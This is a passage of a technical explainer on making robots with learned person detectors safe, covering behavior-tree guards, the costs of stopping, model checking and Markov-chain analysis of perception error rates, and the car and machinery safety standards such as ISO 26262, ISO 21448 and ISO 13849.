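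Changing to a hazard guard doesn't help. The engineer would then use any_of, which is true if at least one detector reports a person. It is false for an empty list, so the robot still drives. py_trees avoids the problem in its own combined check by raising an error if the list has fewer than two conditions. Engineers who use all_of can check that the number of conditions equals the number of cameras on the robot.

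### What caution costs

If a model is unsure in 2% of frames, and those frames are scattered, a robot that checks ten times a second brakes about 12 times a minute. Confident false alarms cause more needless stops, and so do input checks, each of which has its own false-alarm rate.

Slowing down when the model's score indicates uncertainty is less disruptive than stopping. The tree can do this with a condition node that tests the score and a middle branch that drives slowly. At half a meter per second, the warehouse robot needs about 12 centimeters to stop instead of 50. If a worker is two meters ahead, the detector also gets more than twice as many images before the robot must brake to avoid a collision.

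Stopping can also cause deadlock, because waiting doesn't light a dark aisle or remove a coat from its hook. If the image doesn't change, the model keeps giving the same answer and the robot waits forever. A battery check that blocked the whole tree, as described in the py_trees_ros tutorial, would keep the robot from driving to its charger. Every conservative default therefore needs a way to end the deadlock, such as the soda robot's light switch or the smoothie robot's call to staff.

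People who find a guard too cautious may remove it. Nav2 makes this easy by letting users exclude a sensor from the Collision Detector while the robot is running, or switch off the check on the age of its data by setting the limit to zero. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2018 that Uber had disabled emergency braking in its self-driving test cars while they were under computer control, to reduce erratic behavior. One of these cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that emergency braking was needed.

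Stopping is itself dangerous in some places. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a robot that stops in a doorway can block an escape route. The Collision Monitor stops sending its zero-speed command after one second by default because, according to Nav2, other systems may need to move the robot away from a near collision.

A drone can't stop and wait indefinitely, because hovering uses up its battery. If the model returns "unknown" when checking whether the landing site is clear, the drone can hover and look again, but with 20% of its charge left and 4% used per minute, it has five minutes before it falls. The designer has to choose a charge level at which the drone lands even if the answer is still "unknown", and place that rule to the left of the one that makes it wait.

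## What proofs and safety standards can establish

If an engineer puts the drone's low-charge rule to the left of the waiting rule, software called a *model checker* can check that the low-charge rule always takes priority. It explores every state that the tree and its surroundings can reach. It either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of ticks that ends in a violation.

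The tool described in *BehaVerify* found such a violation in a published drone tree. The property required the drone to land whenever its battery was critical. In the counterexample, the battery ran low and then became critical, but a Sequence with memory resumed its running child and skipped the battery checks, so the drone did not land. The tree's original developers missed this only because they had never used their own tool to check a property about the battery.

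### If the condition is right, the tree is safe

*Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues, 2024) defines a check as a node that always reports its condition correctly. A proof that a tree is safe under this definition therefore assumes that its checks are correct, and does not establish whether a camera and a trained model get the condition right.

Suppose an engineer models the warehouse robot's hazard guard with a variable that records whether a person is near and can change freely between ticks. If PersonNear? reads this variable directly and Stop always returns Running, the checker proves that Drive never runs while a person is near.

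If PersonNear? can return either status regardless of the variable, the checker finds a counterexample one tick long, in which a person is near, PersonNear? returns Failure and Drive runs. Rearranging the nodes can't remove this counterexample without also stopping the robot on an empty floor, because the tree receives the same Failure when a person is missed as when no one is there.

Some properties still hold whatever the condition returns, for example that Drive never runs on a tick when PersonNear? returns Success. This property is worth checking because it fails if the model also lets Stop return Failure after a brake fault.

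### A neural network written out as a table

BehaVerify can include a neural network in the proof if the network's inputs are whole numbers within fixed limits. It runs the network once on every combination of inputs and writes the outputs into the model as a table. The checker then looks up outputs in the table instead of analyzing the network's layers.

In the published experiment, a drone flew to random goals on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. The network received the coordinates of the drone and the goal as four numbers, and chose one of four directions or no move. Each number had ten possible values, so the table had 10,000 rows, one for each combination. The proof is exact for that network because the table contains its actual outputs rather than an approximation.

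Serbinowska's group tested two networks, one with 100% accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95%. Neither could steer the drone into an obstacle, but only the network with 100% accuracy always brought it to a reachable goal. The other sometimes output a move that made no progress. Because a network of this kind always gives the same output for the same input, it then repeated that move and the drone stayed where it was. An error rate of 0.05% was therefore enough to cause a permanent failure.

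These networks chose actions, but a learned condition could be turned into a table in the same way. Suppose a small network uses a person's distance and direction and the robot's speed to classify the person as near or not. With 50 possible distances, 36 directions and 10 speeds, the table would have 18,000 rows. The proof would still assume that the distance and direction are correct.

Building the table is infeasible for camera images because the resources it requires grow with the number of possible inputs. Even an 8 × 8 image in pure black and white has 2⁶⁴ possible versions, about 18 quintillion. For a 400 × 600-pixel grayscale image with 256 brightness levels, the number of possible versions has about 578,000 digits.

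BehaVerify also has modes that translate a network's layers into formulas, which avoids the table. But somebody still has to state the property to be proved, which is the other problem with images. "PersonNear? returns Success for every image that shows a person within two meters" is a proof goal only if a formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a person, and anyone who could write that formula would have little need to train a detector. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) cites earlier work that considers such a specification infeasible.

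In its analysis, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a generative model that turns the system's state and a random code into an observation, so that a verifier can analyze the whole loop. The result applies only to images this model can produce, so it doesn't cover a kneeling worker in a dim aisle if the model can't generate a realistic image of one.

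### Replacing the camera with its error rates

A more modest approach leaves out the images and models only how often the perception software gets each situation wrong. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to an experimental Boeing system that steers an airplane along the center line of a taxiway. The system's neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the plane's position and heading from a camera image.

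They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labeled images and counted its answers for each true state. For the heading, divided into three classes, this gave the following probabilities:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated negative angle | Estimated positive angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Negative angle | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Positive angle | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

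In the model, a random draw from this table replaces the camera and the network. The controller and the plane's movement follow fixed rules, so the whole loop becomes a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a probability for each step from one to another. The program PRISM then computes the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns too far. For 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second, regardless of the network's size.

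The 0% in the table may be too low. TaxiNet made that error in none of 2,101 images, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.14%, but a zero in the chain rules the error out entirely. If a person detector missed nobody in 300 test encounters, the same method would produce a proof that the robot never hits anyone, even though the detector might still miss people. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals to allow for the limited data, but they left out the transitions that never occurred in it. That calculation was much slower and got no further than four steps in two hours.

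They also tested a run-time check that rejects an image if the network's internal activity resembles its activity during known errors. About 82% of the images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% without the check. The computed probability of leaving the taxiway also fell, with only a small chance that the system would give up after repeated rejections.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) builds on this kind of table to choose actions while a system runs. Because the software cannot observe the true state, it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities from the model's outputs.

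### The person-near tree as a Markov chain

Badithela and colleagues work out an example similar to the warehouse one. A car approaches a stretch of sidewalk that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and it must stop just before that stretch if and only if there is a pedestrian. The error table gives the probability of each label at each step, and the probability of a whole drive is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Since a needless stop also breaks the rules, tuning the classifier to miss as few pedestrians as possible isn't always the best way to satisfy them.

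For the hazard guard, suppose a worker kneels two meters ahead of the robot for ten seconds, and the detector misses 10% of frames. Assuming the robot starts and stops instantly keeps the Markov chain small, because the state is then just the robot's distance from the worker, in steps of ten centimeters. On each tick, PersonNear? returns a false Failure with probability 0.1, and the robot moves one step closer. Otherwise, it stays put.

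The robot touches the worker if the detector misses the worker on at least 20 of the 100 ticks, which has a probability of about 0.2%. If the worker stays for 30 seconds, the probability of contact is 98%. The detector is right nine times out of ten, but the tree does not retain detections from one tick to the next, so the robot moves forward about ten centimeters a second.

The two-second timer described earlier fixes this by letting the robot set off again only after 20 consecutive frames without a detection. The probability of contact within ten seconds then falls below 10⁻¹⁸.

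That figure depends entirely on independent errors. The table compares it with the detector from the earlier example, which also misses 10% of frames on average but never finds the person in 5% of encounters:

| Guard and length of encounter | Contact if errors are independent | Contact if 5% of people are never found |
|---|---|---|
| No timer, 10 seconds | 0.2% | 5% |
| No timer, 30 seconds | 98% | 21% |
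| Two-second timer, 10 seconds | below 10⁻¹⁸ | 5% |

PRISM would compute either column correctly. The timer is an excellent remedy for scattered misses and does nothing for a worker whom the detector never finds. (Without a timer, repeated errors can even help, because the detector is more reliable in the remaining encounters.)

An engineer can fix the model by adding the kind of encounter to its state, so that a hard encounter stays hard from tick to tick. Someone then has to measure how common hard encounters are, because the error rate per frame doesn't show this. In vehicle-following tests in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the share of collision-free runs stopped rising once the vehicle detected the one ahead about 75% of the time. Even a low detection rate could be enough to avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were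 short.

*The missing link* (2021) builds this into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It first defines the dangerous sequences of errors. For instance, a car that repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position may get that vehicle's speed wrong and turn left in front of it. A separate formula then bounds the probability of each sequence from the error rates per frame, and the formula can vary with driving conditions.

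### When the lights go out

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images, and that the test images are independent samples from it. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, studied the effect of lighting changes by splitting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network's heading accuracy was 91% on the bright images and 54% on the dark ones.

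They then computed the probability that the plane strays too far from the center line during two stretches of 20 steps each, given that it most likely starts centered and straight:

| First stretch, second stretch | Probability of error (worst case) |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| One error table for all images | 30.7% |

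The single table's figure is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark evening. This is a reason to give the warehouse robot separate error tables for well-lit and dim aisles, which would also stay valid if training changed how often the robot uses each type of aisle.

Watson and colleagues add a rule for stretches that come in an unknown order. If the probability of an error is at most ε in every kind of stretch, and the starting conditions assumed for ε hold again at the end of each stretch, the probability of an error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1%, this bound reaches 63% after 100 stretches, so a guarantee for one aisle may be of little use over a working day.

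Someone still has to notice when a condition that nobody listed arises. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, give each error rate an interval instead of a single value and compute the worst case within the intervals. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its true error rates lie inside them. The result is a statement such as "with 90% confidence, the system is safe in at least 99% of runs here". If the new environment differs, the 90% confidence drops, which is more useful than reporting a 99% that no longer applies. But the data must include the true states, so people have to label images from the new environment before they can rely on the old proof.

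### Error bounds for a measured distance

All these methods treat perception as a choice between labels. If a model instead estimates a number, such as the distance to the nearest person, an engineer can bound its error and reuse the argument that worked for the battery gauge. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) does this with bounds that depend on the system's state, because a camera may be accurate in some positions and poor in others.

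The method divides the possible states into regions and finds the largest error in each region for every recorded run. From these errors, conformal prediction calculates a bound η for each region, which the error in a new run exceeds with probability at most αᵢ. Because the probabilities αᵢ add up to α, the union bound implies that all errors in a new run stay within their regions' bounds with probability at least 1 − α. A separate program then computes every state the system could reach with errors within those bounds. If none of those states is dangerous, the new run is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

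Suppose a warehouse robot's distance estimates for people closer than two meters are off by at most 10 centimeters in 98% of runs, and its estimates for people farther away are off by at most 40 centimeters in 97% of runs. Both bounds then hold together in at least 95% of runs. If the limit is 1.5 meters, PersonNear? can then return Success whenever the estimate is below 1.6 meters.

The method uses the largest error in a whole run, so repeated errors within the run don't invalidate it, though they do invalidate the Markov chain. It requires new runs to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

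Geng and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must drive back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions, the computed range of positions was 21% narrower in total than with the best competing method, whose bounds depended on time instead of state. The bounds held in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs, against a target of 95%. The computation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the competing method.

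The method helps little when the detector finds no one, because there is no distance whose error it can bound. An engineer could count "nobody" as an infinite distance, but if the detector missed the person in more than a share αᵢ of the runs with someone in the region, the bound would also be infinite and the proof would fail. The proof should fail in that case, but the engineer is left without a usable margin. A confidence of 95% also still leaves one run in 20 outside the proof.

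### Standards for cars: malfunctions and insufficient perception

A developer who can't prove that perception is correct can still argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and safety standards set out how to make that argument. The two main standards for cars cover risks with different causes.

ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest. In the hazard analysis behind the Renault supervisor, Conejo and colleagues rate the failure of control software to follow the speed limit or the planned path in three situations. The level ranges from B in the mildest situation to D on a one-lane road in heavy traffic and bad weather, with pedestrians trying to cross.

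When a detector misses a worker, nothing has malfunctioned, so this standard doesn't fit the case well. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers functional insufficiencies such as a miss, in which the system works as built. Conejo and colleagues refer to "system failures" under both standards, which blurs the distinction. Developers applying ISO 21448 look for conditions that trigger such errors, such as dim light or an unusual posture, then improve the function or restrict where it may operate. The standard sets no maximum miss rate, so the developer has to justify one.

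Conejo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no standard dealt specifically with the safety of fully automated cars, whose deep-learning software is hard to explain and to test repeatably. They mention UL 4600, which is used mainly in the United States and emphasizes continuous evaluation of the remaining risk. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary standard (a "publicly available specification") on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, followed in December 2024. It extends the approach of the two older standards to training data, model testing and monitoring in use. It too describes a process rather than a score that a system must reach.

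Learned perception can therefore form part of an approved car, but the safety argument has to cover the whole vehicle. BMW's assessment of its traffic-jam system, for example, relied on several kinds of sensor and a narrow set of driving conditions. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue more generally that a model's strong benchmark score does not show that the system around it is safe. They want each learned component to have a written contract stating the conditions in which its answers should be reliable, and to report "unknown" outside those conditions. A classical condition node can report only success or failure, so a behavior tree needs extra nodes to implement the contract.

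### Standards for machines: a rate per hour

The warehouse robot is a machine, so other rules apply. Ghzouli and colleagues explain that most industrial robots in the EU need a risk assessment, but find that the Machinery Directive and the general standard ISO 12100 offer no guidance for intelligent robots that work alongside people.

More specific standards set a *performance level* for each safety function, from a to e. In ISO 13849-1, level d requires, among other things, fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, generally requires this level for detecting people. The level applies to the whole chain from the sensor to the brakes. If the stop command passes through a behavior tree, that chain includes the tree library and the computer it runs on, so even a perfect detector wouldn't be enough to meet the requirement.

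The hourly figure covers equipment failures, not people whom working equipment overlooks, but it can still serve as a yardstick for misses. If the robot meets ten workers an hour and its guard misses 1% of them, a dangerous miss occurs every ten hours on average, a rate 100,000 times the limit for level d. To stay within the limit, the guard could miss at most one worker in ten million. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 30 million separate encounters without a miss, or more than 340 years of nonstop driving by one robot.

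Laboratories test what safety laser scanners can detect using standard objects, such as a dark cylinder about as thick as a leg. This works because a scanner's performance depends on physical properties like size and reflectivity. Nobody has a comparable set of objects for testing a trained detector. Detecting a hundred mannequins would be little evidence that it would detect a worker kneeling behind a pallet in a winter coat.

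The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. Manufacturers will need an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A person detector whose weights stay fixed after delivery arguably doesn't evolve, so this rule may not cover it. Even then, the detector would still have to meet the Regulation's general safety requirements.

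The Regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. For a behavior tree, the record would have to include the scores and images, because node statuses alone don't show a missed detection.

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

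A learned PersonNear? condition has little chance of meeting these requirements today if it is the only thing that stops a warehouse robot for people. A manufacturer can instead let a certified laser scanner cut power to the wheels through its own circuit, outside the tree, and use the learned condition to slow the robot earlier and more gently. If the detector misses a worker whom the scanner can see, the robot brakes hard when the worker comes within the scanner's zone. The manufacturer doesn't have to claim a miss rate for the detector, as long as the scanner's zone is large enough for the robot to stop from full speed.
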